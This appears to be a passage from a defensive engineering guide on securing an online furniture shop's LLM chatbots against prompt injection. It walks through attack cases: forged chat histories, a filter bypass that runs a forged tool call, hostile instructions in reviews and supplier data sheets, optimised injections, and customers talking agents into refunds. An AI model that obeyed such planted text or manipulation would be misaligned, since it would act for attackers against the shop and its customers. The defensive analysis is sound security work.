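The server looks up the earlier messages, gives the new text the user role and ignores any other field in the request. Microsoft's security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects browsers to AI agents, also recommends that a server under the developer's control build the messages and choose the tools, so that only the text of the user's message comes from outside. Conversation numbers should be long and random, and the server has to check that each one belongs to the customer who sends it. Otherwise a visitor who obtained another customer's number could read or continue that customer's chat.

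This requires storage. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, warn of the cost of keeping every user's chat history and suggest signatures, which scale better. Both work at Microsoft, and storage is a bigger concern for a provider with millions of users than for a furniture shop. A long chat at Tarnbrook takes up less space than one product photo. The shop also needs a record of what its chatbot promised, in case a customer makes a claim like Moffatt's. The larger burden is the personal data in stored chats, which Tarnbrook has to protect and eventually delete.

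With signatures, the browser keeps the history but can't change it unnoticed. The server computes a short code from each message and a secret key, and sends the code with the message. When the history comes back, the server recomputes each code and rejects any message whose code doesn't match. A visitor without the key can't produce a valid code for a forged message.

How well this works depends on what the code covers. Suppose Tarnbrook signs only the role and the text. A customer asks in one chat whether the shop will refund a sideboard that arrived broken, and the assistant answers "Yes, in full." The customer then opens another chat, asks for a refund on an undamaged table bought two years ago, and inserts the signed answer from the first chat. The signature is still valid because the assistant wrote those words.

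Including the conversation number in the signature stops this trick, but the customer can still move the "Yes, in full" from one question to another within the same chat. If the signature also covers the position, the answer is valid only as, say, the fourth message of that chat. That leaves one more gap. The customer can return to an earlier point and ask a different question, which produces two valid versions of the third message and two of the fourth. They can then combine the question from one version with the answer from the other. To prevent that, each signature should also cover the one before it:

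`signature(n) = code(key, conversation, n, role, text, signature(n−1))`

*VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable chat transcripts, records a question and its answer as one unit, only after the server has returned the answer. This also prevents anyone from pairing a question with another question's answer.

Even a complete chain doesn't stop a customer from sending an older, shorter version of the conversation. If the assistant has just refused a credit, the customer can remove the refusal and try again with different wording, as often as they like. The server can detect this only if it stores the length of each conversation. Since that already requires storing data for every chat, a shop of Tarnbrook's size may as well store the messages.

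Some developers let the browser send the history and then filter out anything that looks dangerous. A flaw in Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, shows how this can fail. A history can contain tool calls as well as text, and if the last message is a tool call without a result, the toolkit runs it. According to Rapid7, the toolkit had a filter to remove such calls from the end of a history sent by a browser, but the filter located the end before it deleted other forbidden messages. An attacker could put a forged tool call second to last and a forbidden system message last. The filter deleted the system message, which left the tool call at the end, and the toolkit ran it with the attacker's arguments. At Tarnbrook, such a call could have issued a credit that no model had requested.

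The guidance for Strands Agents, another toolkit, is to build the history from the developer's own application and never from input that a caller can shape. Vercel's widely used AI SDK silently accepted system messages in a caller-supplied history until version 6.0.170, according to Aikido's *ai is vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. A later release note, Vercel's *ai@6.0.188*, describes an agent component that rejects them unless the developer explicitly allows them. An auditor should check which version a shop has installed and whether anyone has switched the old behaviour back on.

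In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, by Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), checks on the stored history detected all 126 changes in the tests of each model, without a false alarm. But a valid history can still contain an injection. A customer can type an invented transcript into the ordinary message field, and the server will correctly record that the customer sent it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) covers attackers who can use only that field and tamper with the apparent history through it. Such a transcript arrives with the user role and is much less effective than a real forgery, as the last column of the table above indicates.

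Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own server, which fixed the flaw on about half of the 8,000 sites. It had also adopted stricter system prompts that forbid coding. The maker of the second most popular plugin left the flaw in place, explaining that some workflows depend on modifying messages, but added a warning to the log when someone forges a message. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the study appeared.

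### Giving outside text the lowest role

The plugins' other weakness is how they handle third-party text. Fifteen of them offer a crawler, a program that copies a website's pages into the chatbot's knowledge base. These crawlers remove the HTML and keep all visible text, so a product description and the reviews beneath it become one document.

Kaya and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice, without planting any text themselves. They randomly chose 100 shops that used the most popular plugin. Customers could leave reviews or comments at 41 of them, and 36 of those displayed them on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the review. The real number is probably higher, since the researchers stopped after five questions per chatbot and some chatbots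 did not answer questions about customers.

After retrieving a passage, the plugin adds it to the prompt under a message role. Seven plugins used the system role, four the assistant role and three the user role. Only one used the tool role, which providers intend for outside data, and it did so because it relied on OpenAI's own retrieval tool.

In the laboratory, the team posted a comment on a product page that instructed the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand of bottle. An innocent customer then asked about the product. The researchers counted a hijack only if the chatbot both ran that search and showed the resulting links. They tried each position for the retrieved text, with and without tags around it. The ranges below cover the three system prompts and give the average number of hijacks in ten runs:

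| Place of the retrieved text | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Appended to the system prompt | 3.2–4.1 | 2.8–3.9 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 2.4–3.8 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Assistant message | 1.0–1.5 | 1.8–2.1 |
| User message | 3.1–3.8 | 2.4–3.2 |
| Tool message | 0.6–1.3 | 0.7–0.9 |

Moving untagged text from the system prompt to a tool message prevented at least two thirds of the hijacks. This is usually a small change for a developer, and it should come first. Some of the more capable models, such as GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, gained the most. They were easy to hijack through the system prompt, possibly because they are better at following any instructions placed there.

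Newer models haven't made the tool role safe by itself. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations in July 2026, partly in a simulated shop where the attacker's instruction was in a product description. On average, the models kept to the system prompt in 84.6% of cases when a user's message conflicted with it, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% when text from a tool conflicted with that task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on the tool test and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%, so the protection that correct labels give depends heavily on the model. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, but a perfect score for one model would not help the company sell its products.

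Developers also put customers' text into the system prompt without thinking of it as a risk. If Tarnbrook's system prompt begins with the customer's name, anyone who can choose an account name can write part of that prompt. GitHub has a code-scanning rule that flags user input in system prompts and tool descriptions. GitHub recommends putting such text in the user role or, where the system prompt has to vary, using a fixed list of permitted values. Tarnbrook can use such a list to let customers choose between "brief" and "detailed" answers, because the server inserts one of two sentences that Tarnbrook's developers wrote.

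It is safest to leave reviews out of the prompt entirely. Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster, a tool that finds user-written content so that a crawler can skip it. It groups the text on a page by its place in the HTML structure and uses a language model to identify which groups look like comments, based on signs such as usernames, dates and star ratings. It then marks the whole container around them. On 30 pages from ten real shops, it found all the right containers and wrongly marked one other. At about $0.05 a page, scanning 2,000 product pages would cost around $100. UGCBuster's language model still has to read the reviews, so a reviewer could try to word a review so that the model classifies it as product copy.

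Tarnbrook doesn't need this tool for its own site. Its developers know which template prints the reviews, and they can fill the knowledge base from the product database instead of crawling finished pages. But the advice chat then loses the information in reviews from buyers with narrow hallways. If Tarnbrook wants to keep that information, it can have a quarantined model read the reviews.

The server should log the source of each remaining passage of outside text, for example "review 48213, customer 9917, retrieved 3 December". People who write reviews must not be able to alter this log. Only two of the plugins that copied website content showed the retrieved passages in their dashboards. With the others, an owner who saw a strange answer couldn't find the review behind it. Kaya and colleagues also reported the risk from reviews to the makers of the two most popular plugins, but neither had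 acted on it by publication.

### Why marks around a text are not a boundary

Many developers put marks, or delimiters, around third-party text and tell the model that everything between them is data. The effect is uneven, as the second column of the table above shows. Tags prevented most hijacks when the text was in a separate system message to an OpenAI model, but they changed little in a tool message. Under the assistant role they increased hijacks, mostly because of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

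Later studies also found that delimiters have a small effect. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), they lowered the average attack success rate for one model from 7.93% to 6.51%. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested five models at Amazon and found a drop from 17.0% to 15.6%. Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better in both studies, and lowered the rate to 10.4% in the Amazon tests. This adds a few tokens per call and is worth trying at Tarnbrook.

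These tests used attacks written in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes what happens when the attacker can adapt. Delimiters and repeated requests held the success rate as low as 1% against a standard set of attacks. When the researchers let a search program keep rewriting the attack until it worked, more than 95% of attempts succeeded against either defence. A reviewer at Tarnbrook can't see the prompt and would need to post many reviews to search this way, but somebody using the chat box can keep trying new attacks.

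Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why labels and marks fail in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They put identical passages of web text under each role label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since only the labels differed, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied it to messages from real users that they had relabelled as tool output. The label did not determine how the models represented these messages, since in all four open models examined, the classifier gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role never more than 20%.

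A model seems to identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when a classifier rated the command least like a user's message, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like one. A plain sentence claiming that the next lines come from the user can also make the model treat them as the user's.

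This seems to conflict with the large benefit that Kaya and colleagues found for the tool role, but the two studies used different models, and Ye and colleagues did find that the label shifts the model's representation somewhat. A label can make a model less likely to obey injected instructions on average and still fail when the text sounds enough like a customer. Delimiters are probably weaker than role labels because they are ordinary text that anyone can write. When McCauley and colleagues added fake boundaries that made the instruction appear to be outside the surrounding data, average compliance with the user's task fell from 75.4% to 69.6%. A server can make delimiters harder to copy by choosing new random ones for each request and removing anything similar from the text. This stops a reviewer from closing the delimited section early, but a sentence in the review can still sound as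 if it came from someone else.

Marks also don't stop false statements that contain no instruction. According to *PARSE* (2026), they give the model no signal when an attack imitates the content of the document around it. In one case built by Zhang and colleagues, an agent settles a dispute about a damaged item, and the order record authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence mentions a nonexistent policy of adding $175 for repairs. Even if this text is clearly marked as the buyer's, the model can still pay $1,074.99. In the Amazon tests, false claims about the current state of affairs succeeded 18.6% of the time without delimiters and 18.9% with them. The user's request in every case had already stated which source should settle the question, so naming the trusted source isn't enough either. A check in code against the order record would catch the extra $175.

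### Writing instructions that may leak

Since strict system prompts didn't protect the notification tool, Kaya and colleagues had a language model add rules to the tool's own instructions. Some were general, such as ignoring any text that asks for the tool or tries to change its arguments, and others were specific, such as using only the configured channel and topics. Attack success rates fell by 40–75%. Adding such rules takes almost no effort, but the study's academic reviewers noted that nobody knows how well its defences would work against attackers who adapt to them. The server can also fill in the channel itself, instead of relying on an instruction, so that no wording can change it.

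Stricter wording still helps on newer models, but how much it helps varies greatly. When McCauley and colleagues told models to ignore attempts to override a rule in the system prompt, average compliance in direct conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact words of the refusal, but models then failed the test if they kept the rule and worded the refusal differently. A detailed warning about instructions in tool output raised average compliance in those conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at nearly the same level and reached only 35.2%. Tarnbrook should therefore test each wording change on the model it uses, and test again when it switches models.

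The system prompt is not a safe place for secrets, however it is worded. With the history on the server, the laboratory attacks almost never extracted a strict system prompt, but those attacks were simple. In the 2026 tests, models followed the system prompt's restrictions on disclosing information in 82.0% of conflicts on average. The software around the model can also leak the prompt. Four of the 17 plugins exposed it in plain text, and a fifth connected the visitor's browser directly to the model's provider, which revealed the key to the shop's paid account. After Kaya and colleagues reported the leaks, one of the four makers quickly hid the prompt. The maker of the fifth plugin only partly fixed the key leak, even after a second notice.

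Tarnbrook can test each line of its system prompt by asking whether it would mind seeing that line on a public forum. Tone, permitted subjects and the returns policy pass. A discount code for unhappy customers, the lowest price the shop would accept, the password for the order system and anything about another customer fail. An instruction to keep the prompt confidential can stay in, as long as nothing depends on it. If the assistant has to work with a secret, the secret can stay in the software behind a tool. For example, the checkout can hold the list of discount codes, so the model can't reveal it. When a customer enters a code, the model passes it to the checkout, which reports whether the code is valid for that order.

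## Keeping reviews and supplier text away from the model that decides

Tarnbrook's review summary has no tools and no secrets, which makes it the easiest feature to rebuild so that outside text can do little harm. The obvious design puts one product's reviews into a prompt and asks for the good and bad points. A developer who wants to make fewer model calls, or to add a paragraph comparing products, might put the reviews of all 40 sideboards into the same prompt. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a product recommender that works like this. A review can contain an instruction about any product in the prompt, so a review of one sideboard can change what customers read about the other 39.

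### One hostile review among a hundred

A simple injection in one review usually fails when the model summarizes it alongside many honest reviews. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, took Amazon products with 100 reviews each and put an instruction in a single review to make the summary call the product useless. A standard injection, worded as if the task were complete and earlier instructions no longer applied, succeeded 5.9% of the time on average. Such attacks work best at the end of a prompt, and a reviewer can't know where the shop's software will put the review.

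ObliInjection is designed to work wherever the hostile review appears among the others. The attacker has a language model write imitation reviews, then runs a program that repeatedly changes the wording around the planted instruction. After each change, the program shuffles the hostile review into a small sample of imitations and measures how likely a model is to produce the attacker's sentence. It keeps the versions that do best on average over many samples and orders. Although the text was tuned in groups of about ten reviews, it also worked among 100 real ones, with an average attack success rate of 99.0% on seven models. The rate was 97.1% on products not used in the tuning.

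The attacker controlled only 1% of the reviews but needed good access to the model. The program did its tuning with the weights of those seven models, which anyone can download. A review tuned on five downloadable models succeeded 24.0% of the time on GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. That rose to 95.2% when the program made 120,000 queries and could also read the probabilities that GPT-4o's interface reported for its output. The resulting text succeeded 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. A shop that rents a closed model is therefore harder to attack this way than the 99% suggests, but it isn't safe. Labelling each review with a number hardly helped, since the attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time on the seven open models.

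More recent work suggests that length itself makes prompts vulnerable. *LongPIBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, reports that defences that held on short inputs failed more often as the researchers added harmless text. In its tests, attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injection, went from never succeeding to succeeding 78% of the time. The products with the most reviews may therefore be the easiest to attack.

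A hostile text can change how a model treats other texts even when the model doesn't obey it. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for recommendations. One of the four documents about the target brand contained a hidden instruction to recommend it. GPT-4o mini then put the product in its top two 40% of the time instead of 17%, and three GPT-5 models also recommended it more often. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 54% to 8%. When Paeng added ordinary promotional language to the same document, Opus never recommended the product in 50 trials. With that document removed, the figure was 28%, so the injection had also cancelled out the brand's three untouched documents.

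Opus recommended other brands without giving a warning. A rival could exploit this by planting a clumsy instruction in favour of a competitor's product. Paeng tested recommendations, and nobody has shown the same effect in review summaries. The risk is still a good reason not to let a model read one customer's text next to another's.

### One call per review, and ordinary code to count

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a design called map-reduce for the product recommender. The name comes from distributed computing, where a "map" step processes each item separately and a "reduce" step combines the results. At Tarnbrook it would work like this:

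1. The developers write five yes/no questions about sideboards: whether the drawers stick, whether it arrived damaged, whether the colour matches the pictures, whether it wobbles, and whether it went through a narrow hallway.
2. For each new review, the server makes a fresh call to a quarantined model. The prompt contains only the five questions and that one review.
3. The model returns five values in a fixed format, such as `{"drawers_stick": true, "damaged": false, "colour_matches": true, "wobbles": false, "fits_hallway": true}`.
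4. Code checks that there are exactly five fields and that each is true or false, and discards anything else. It stores the values with the numbers of the review and the product, which it takes from the shop's database.
5. Code counts the answers for each product and puts the totals on the product page.

Most model providers can enforce the format in step 3, but Tarnbrook's own check in step 4 is free and doesn't depend on the provider. The product number has to come from the database. If the model supplied it, a review of one sideboard could be counted toward another.

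A hostile review can still take complete control of the model call that reads it. But that call returns only five yes/no fields, which allow 2⁵ = 32 outputs, and someone could get any of them by writing an ordinary review that made the same claims.

Suppose the oak sideboard has 200 reviews and 60 of them, or 30%, report sticking drawers. If one review is hostile, it can change only its own answer, so the total may be off by one and the page might show 29.5% or 30.5%. Among *n* reviews, *k* planted ones can move the share by at most *k*/*n*, so 20 planted reviews out of 200 can shift it by up to ten percentage points. For example, if none of the 180 genuine buyers had trouble with the drawers but all 20 planted reviews complained about them, the page would show 10% instead of 0%.

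How far one review can move a percentage depends on what the shop divides by. If the page shows the share among reviewers who mention the drawers, and only twelve do, one more review can move it by nearly eight points. If a product has four reviews, each review accounts for 25 points. Tarnbrook can avoid most of this problem by printing counts, such as "60 of 200 buyers", and leaving out the summary until a product has perhaps 20 reviews.

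#### When the reviews are simply fake

An attacker can buy 20 fake reviews instead of using prompt injection, and map-reduce won't detect them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this and consider the design successful if an injection achieves no more than a dishonest review would.

*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested this kind of design against increasing numbers of planted texts. A model forecast events from news articles, with a separate call for each article, and the median was the final forecast. One planted article had almost no effect. When five of about seven forecasts came from planted articles, they determined the median and still reversed 40–52% of the final forecasts, depending on the attacker's aim. A new product with seven reviews is about as exposed to planted reviews.

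The same study tried accepting only articles from well-known publishers. This worked until the attackers put permitted publishers' names on their articles, after which 77% of forecasts flipped. A "verified buyer" label at Tarnbrook should therefore come from the shop's order records, and each order should give one vote. Twenty votes against the oak sideboard would then require 20 purchases. A fraudster might return the furniture, so the shop should also drop votes from refunded orders.

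#### What separate calls cost

Each separate call repeats the instructions. The Amazon reviews in Wang and colleagues' study averaged 40 tokens. At that length, if Tarnbrook's instructions take 150 tokens, 200 separate calls use 38,000 input tokens, while one prompt with all 200 reviews uses 8,150. That makes map-reduce nearly five times as expensive for a single summary.

But Tarnbrook updates the summary whenever a review comes in. With one large prompt, the model rereads all the old reviews at every update, for a total of 834,000 tokens by the time the 200th review arrives. With map-reduce, it reads each review once, for a total of 38,000. So the safer design also uses far fewer tokens in regular use, unless the developers keep changing the questions, which makes the model reread every review. Deleting a hostile review is simple too, because the code removes its five answers and recounts.

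The main loss is nuance. A buyer may write that the drawers stuck in damp weather until they waxed the runners, and the record will show only "yes". Somebody also has to think of the right questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose them, which is fine if that model works from the shop's own description of what a sideboard is for. If it reads the reviews first, a reviewer can influence the questions. Tarnbrook could also add a sixth field to flag reviews that raise something else, so its staff know which ones to read themselves.

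### Summaries that need sentences

A shop that wants a readable paragraph instead of five counts can often have one without showing any reviews to the model that writes it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this method for a system that compares job applicants. A privileged model uses the job advertisement to write a sentence with gaps, and a program fills the gaps with values that quarantined models have extracted from each CV. Tarnbrook's sentence could be "{a} of {n} buyers said the drawers stick, and {b} got it through a narrow hallway." The model that writes this sentence receives the five questions but no customer text.

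Buyers' own words are harder to include because the design keeps out free text. One solution is to have the quarantined model choose a sentence by number. The server splits the review into numbered sentences, the model returns, say, 4, and the server prints sentence 4 in quotation marks with the reviewer's name, so customers can see who wrote it. The page has to display the sentence as plain text so that it can't contain a working link or an image.

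These quotations must not get back into a prompt, which is another reason to fill the advice chat's knowledge base from the product database rather than from finished pages.

Some shops will still prefer a summary by a model that has read all the reviews, since it can mention details such as the wax and the damp weather. They can limit the damage by using a separate prompt for each product, giving the model no tools or customer data, and never passing the summary to another model. A hostile review can then only spoil the summary of its own product. This risk belongs in the lowest row of the earlier ranking, though a court may still treat the summary as the shop's own statement.

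### Passing on a value without reading it

The order assistant needs its tools to act, but it also works with e-mails, uploaded PDFs and couriers' remarks. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting such an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model can send a text to the quarantined model for processing, but it receives only a name that stands for the result. Ordinary software called an orchestrator tracks what each name refers to.

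Suppose a customer asks the order assistant to copy the courier's claim number from an earlier e-mail into a damage report:

1. The privileged model reads the customer's request and asks the orchestrator for the claim number in that e-mail.
2. The orchestrator sends the e-mail to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$CLAIM1`.
3. The privileged model receives only the name and requests the tool call `add_note(text=$CLAIM1)`.
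4. The orchestrator replaces `$CLAIM1` with the stored text and runs the tool.

If the e-mail contains an instruction to issue a credit, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no credit tool, so the worst result is a damage report with nonsense in it. The software that shows damage reports to Tarnbrook's staff and any model that later reads the note must still treat it as untrusted.

The e-mail can't change which actions the privileged model chooses, but it can change the values used in them. If Tarnbrook let the assistant extract an e-mail address in the same way and send the order details there, an attacker could supply their own address and receive the details, even though the assistant had taken exactly the actions the customer asked for. In April 2025, Willison acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and welcomed a successor from Google DeepMind called CaMeL. CaMeL turns the user's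 request into a short program and checks the inputs and outputs of each step, so that data only goes where it should. A shop with a dozen fixed actions can often use something simpler, such as a tool that sends order details only to the address in the customer's account.

Another limit of the pattern, which no check can remove, is that the privileged model can't make a decision that depends on a value it isn't allowed to read. For example, if a customer uploads a repair firm's report, the order assistant can't choose the right kind of return without the report's finding on whether the damage happened in transit.

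### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only if it has a harmless data type. The permitted types are whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and choices from a fixed list written entirely by the developers. The privileged model may not see free text, though the software can still pass it along under a name, as in Willison's pattern.

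For the repair report, Tarnbrook could allow three values:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Cause of damage | transport, assembly, wear, unclear |
| Damaged parts | a whole number from 0 to 20 |
| Repair possible | true or false |

An attacker who controls the report can choose among these values but can't add an instruction to them. Jacob and colleagues also allow lists of such values, but keep them short. A long list of numbers could spell out a sentence letter by letter, which a model might decode. A whole number of unlimited size could also encode a sentence, so it makes sense to limit its range too.

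A structured format isn't enough protection if one of its fields holds text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. When the only measure was requiring agents to send each other messages in JSON, a common structured format, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. Giving the agents separate tools instead reduced this to 0.31%, and combining the two measures stopped all 649. An auditor who hears that a feature uses "structured output" should ask what each field can contain and which model has the tools.

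#### The test on a simulated shop

Jacob and colleagues tried their method on WebShop, a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million real product listings. Unlike a feature that the shop runs, the agent in this test buys for a customer, but it has the same problem of reading reviews before it acts. It received 500 shopping requests, each with conditions such as colour and price, and used GPT-4o to search, open product pages and buy something. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write them.

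In the attack, one randomly chosen review of the right product included a fake official warning that the product was banned. The undefended agent read this on the product page and often left without buying. In the defended version, a quarantined model read each review separately and returned two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The agent received only the median of each rating and the number of reviews.

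| Agent | Requests fully met, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| Defended | 22.4% | 0% |

The researchers ran each request five times and counted a result if it occurred in at least three runs. They calculated the attack success rate only for products that the agent had bought when nobody attacked it.

The fall to zero is expected from the design, since the false warning can't fit in two numbers. The usefulness result is only weak evidence of how much customers lose when a shop reduces reviews to numbers. WebShop scores a purchase by how well it matches the request, and the product page already shows most of what the agent needs for that, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have scored about the same.

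In another of the researchers' tests, an agent running GPT-5.2 had to fix software bugs from written bug reports. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 98.9% to 0%, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the agent that made the repair no longer saw the description of the problem. In a third test, scheduling meetings by e-mail with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 63.0% to 0% and usefulness stayed at about 90%. Unlike a bug description, a meeting time fits into a list of time slots. Most of what Tarnbrook's order assistant needs from outside texts, such as dates, quantities and causes of damage, is more like a meeting time.

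*Twin Agent* (2026) tries to recover some of the lost usefulness by letting the agent that reads untrusted text send short hints to the agent that acts. In tests, this kept much of the original usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks. But a short hint can still contain an instruction, and the design has no formal guarantee. That risk may be acceptable for an assistant that recommends sofas, but a model that can request credits should only receive choices from a fixed list.

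The WebShop design also has a gap that affects shops with outside suppliers. The agent received reviews as numbers but the rest of the product page, including the description, as ordinary text. The attackers in the experiment wrote only reviews. At Tarnbrook, suppliers write the data sheets, so those must get the same treatment as reviews.

### Supplier text that has to get through the search first

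Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. They consider injection through its retrieved documents unlikely because they assume these are internal and include no reviews. Tarnbrook can leave reviews out of its knowledge base, but supplier data sheets still come from outside, and a supplier has a motive to make the advice chat recommend its own sideboard.

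Studies of such attacks have reported success rates of up to about 80%, but most of them placed the manipulated product directly in the model's prompt. In a real shop, the search has to find the product first. Many systems then use a reranker, a second model that sorts the search results and passes on only the best. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven attacks with these steps included, using product listings and search queries from Amazon. The search found ten products, the reranker passed on five, and a model recommended three. The attackers edited the description of a product that the reranker would normally have ranked tenth, so without the edit the final model would not have seen it.

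The table shows how often that product was among the three recommendations, averaged over two search methods. For the middle column, the researchers kept the edited product in the ten search results even if the search would no longer have found it.

| Kind of edit | Always among the search results | Search has to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of tokens tuned on the model's weights (three attacks) | 1–2% | 1–2% |
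| Fixed instruction to override the task | 44% | 15% |
| Text refined by a language model, tree search | 57% | 40% |
| Text refined by a language model, in the style of a review | 55% | 47% |
| Text refined by a language model, in the form of reasoning | 50% | 54% |

The fixed instruction lost most of its effect because it diluted the description. The search compares the words or meaning of the description with the customer's query, and an added paragraph about ignoring instructions is unrelated to sideboards. About 40% of these products dropped out of the search results. Text written as reasoning did slightly better with a real search because it tended to repeat the customer's query. The tuned strings were already ineffective before the search could remove them, so retrieval doesn't explain their failure.

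Earlier success figures for crude instructions are therefore too high for a shop with a normal search, but those for persuasive text hold up better. *SCI-Defense* (2026) repeated the review-style and reasoning attacks without a search step and got the target into the top three in 66.7% and 47.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% without an attack. These figures are of the same order as Yin and colleagues' 47% and 54%, although the products and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GEO-Bench* that the choice of evaluation script alone could change an attack's measured gain five-fold, which is another reason for caution. In their comparison, persuasive rewriting also worked better than tuned strings when the attacker didn't know the shop's prompt.

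Yin and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to manipulate, and they gave it only titles and descriptions. A stronger model that also sees ratings and sales might resist more. But retrieval offers no protection when the software doesn't select among texts. A review summary takes in every review of the product, so a hostile review reaches the model without having to be selected. Yin and colleagues also didn't test ObliInjection, so their result can't be applied to it.

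For the advice chat, Tarnbrook can read each data sheet once, when the supplier delivers it. A quarantined model extracts width, depth, height, weight, material and colour as numbers or choices from a fixed list, and the server stores them in the product database. When a customer asks for an oak sideboard less than 78 centimetres deep, the privileged model turns the request into a search, and code finds and sorts the matching products. Persuasive language has no effect because no field stores it. A supplier can still exaggerate its own product's qualities, but it can't make the model say that a competitor's sideboard tends to warp.

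This also solves the problem ranked first earlier, that of reviews in the order assistant. The customer who asked about the doorway can get an answer based on the stored depth and a count such as "41 of 200 buyers got it through a narrow hallway". The privileged model receives these two figures but no reviews. It still reads the customer's message, so direct injection remains possible and the credit tool needs its own limits.

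### False values in the right format

A data type can't show whether a value is true. Depths of 45 and 54 centimetres are both valid whole numbers, and a supplier, or someone with access to the supplier's files, can put the wrong one in the data sheet. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent misinformation.

Models are especially bad at resisting instructions to replace a true fact with a false one. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and suppliers' offers, into structured records. In 3,000 trials they planted instructions to override the task, leave something out, break the format, leak information or replace a true fact with a false one. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, followed the first four kinds in at most 5% of cases but accepted the false fact in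 45%. GPT-4o accepted it every time. The researchers suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like normal work, whereas an order to ignore the instructions is conspicuous. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found more generally that false data that passes for trusted data can still mislead agents whose defences only separate instructions from data.

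Watson and colleagues recommend checking documents against several sources, and Tarnbrook has several. Code can reject implausible measurements, such as a sideboard four metres deep, and hold back any new data sheet that changes a measurement for a product already on sale. The warehouse has the carton's dimensions. A sideboard that arrives assembled can't be larger than its carton, and a carton much deeper than the stated depth is a reason to recheck the data sheet. If returns for "didn't fit" rise after a data sheet changes, somebody should compare the two versions.

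Two sources help only if they are independent. If the supplier filled in the data sheet and the product page from the same file, they will agree even when both are wrong. Having someone in the warehouse measure one of each model may be the simplest way to check the few measurements that decide whether a customer can get the furniture into the house.

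## Limiting what the model can do with orders, discounts and accounts

Even with reviews and data sheets kept out of its prompt, Tarnbrook's order assistant reads whatever customers type, and it can issue credits. It is safest to design its tools as if an attacker could choose every tool call and every argument. The system prompt, the model and its training affect how often an attack succeeds, but only the code that receives the calls limits the most an attack can cost.

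This is pessimistic, since most customers are honest and models refuse many manipulative requests. But a dishonest customer can keep trying, and a shop can't work out its maximum loss from a model's average behaviour.

### When the model has to enforce the rules

Some shops write their refund rules into the system prompt and rely on the model to apply them. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, measured how well this works against customers who want money or favours they aren't entitled to. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts for ten kinds of service, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a shopping hotline. Five models answered each script once, without tools, and two models graded each answer from 0 to 5 by how far it complied with the attack. A grade of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

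About 56% of attacks on the airline succeeded, compared with 28% on the hotel and somewhere between 13% and 17% on the shopping hotline. DeepSeek v3.2 gave in most often, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5 (22.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (14.0%), GPT-4o (8.5%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (6.5%). GPT-4o was the oldest of the five, so a newer model isn't necessarily firmer. The technique mattered too:

| What the customer does | Success rate |
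|---|---|
| Splits the request into harmless-looking parts for the model to combine | 26.2% |
| Adds pressure or extra conditions at the end | 19.3% |
| Gives the model a different role | 12.3% |
| Disguises the request, for example by encoding it | 12.3% |
| Tells the model to ignore its instructions | 10.2% |

The best-known technique came last, so a shop that tests only for that one will overestimate how safe its feature is. The figures are rough, however, because each service had only ten scripts on average, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were both graders and test subjects. A reply that grants a refund also costs the shop nothing until software pays the refund.

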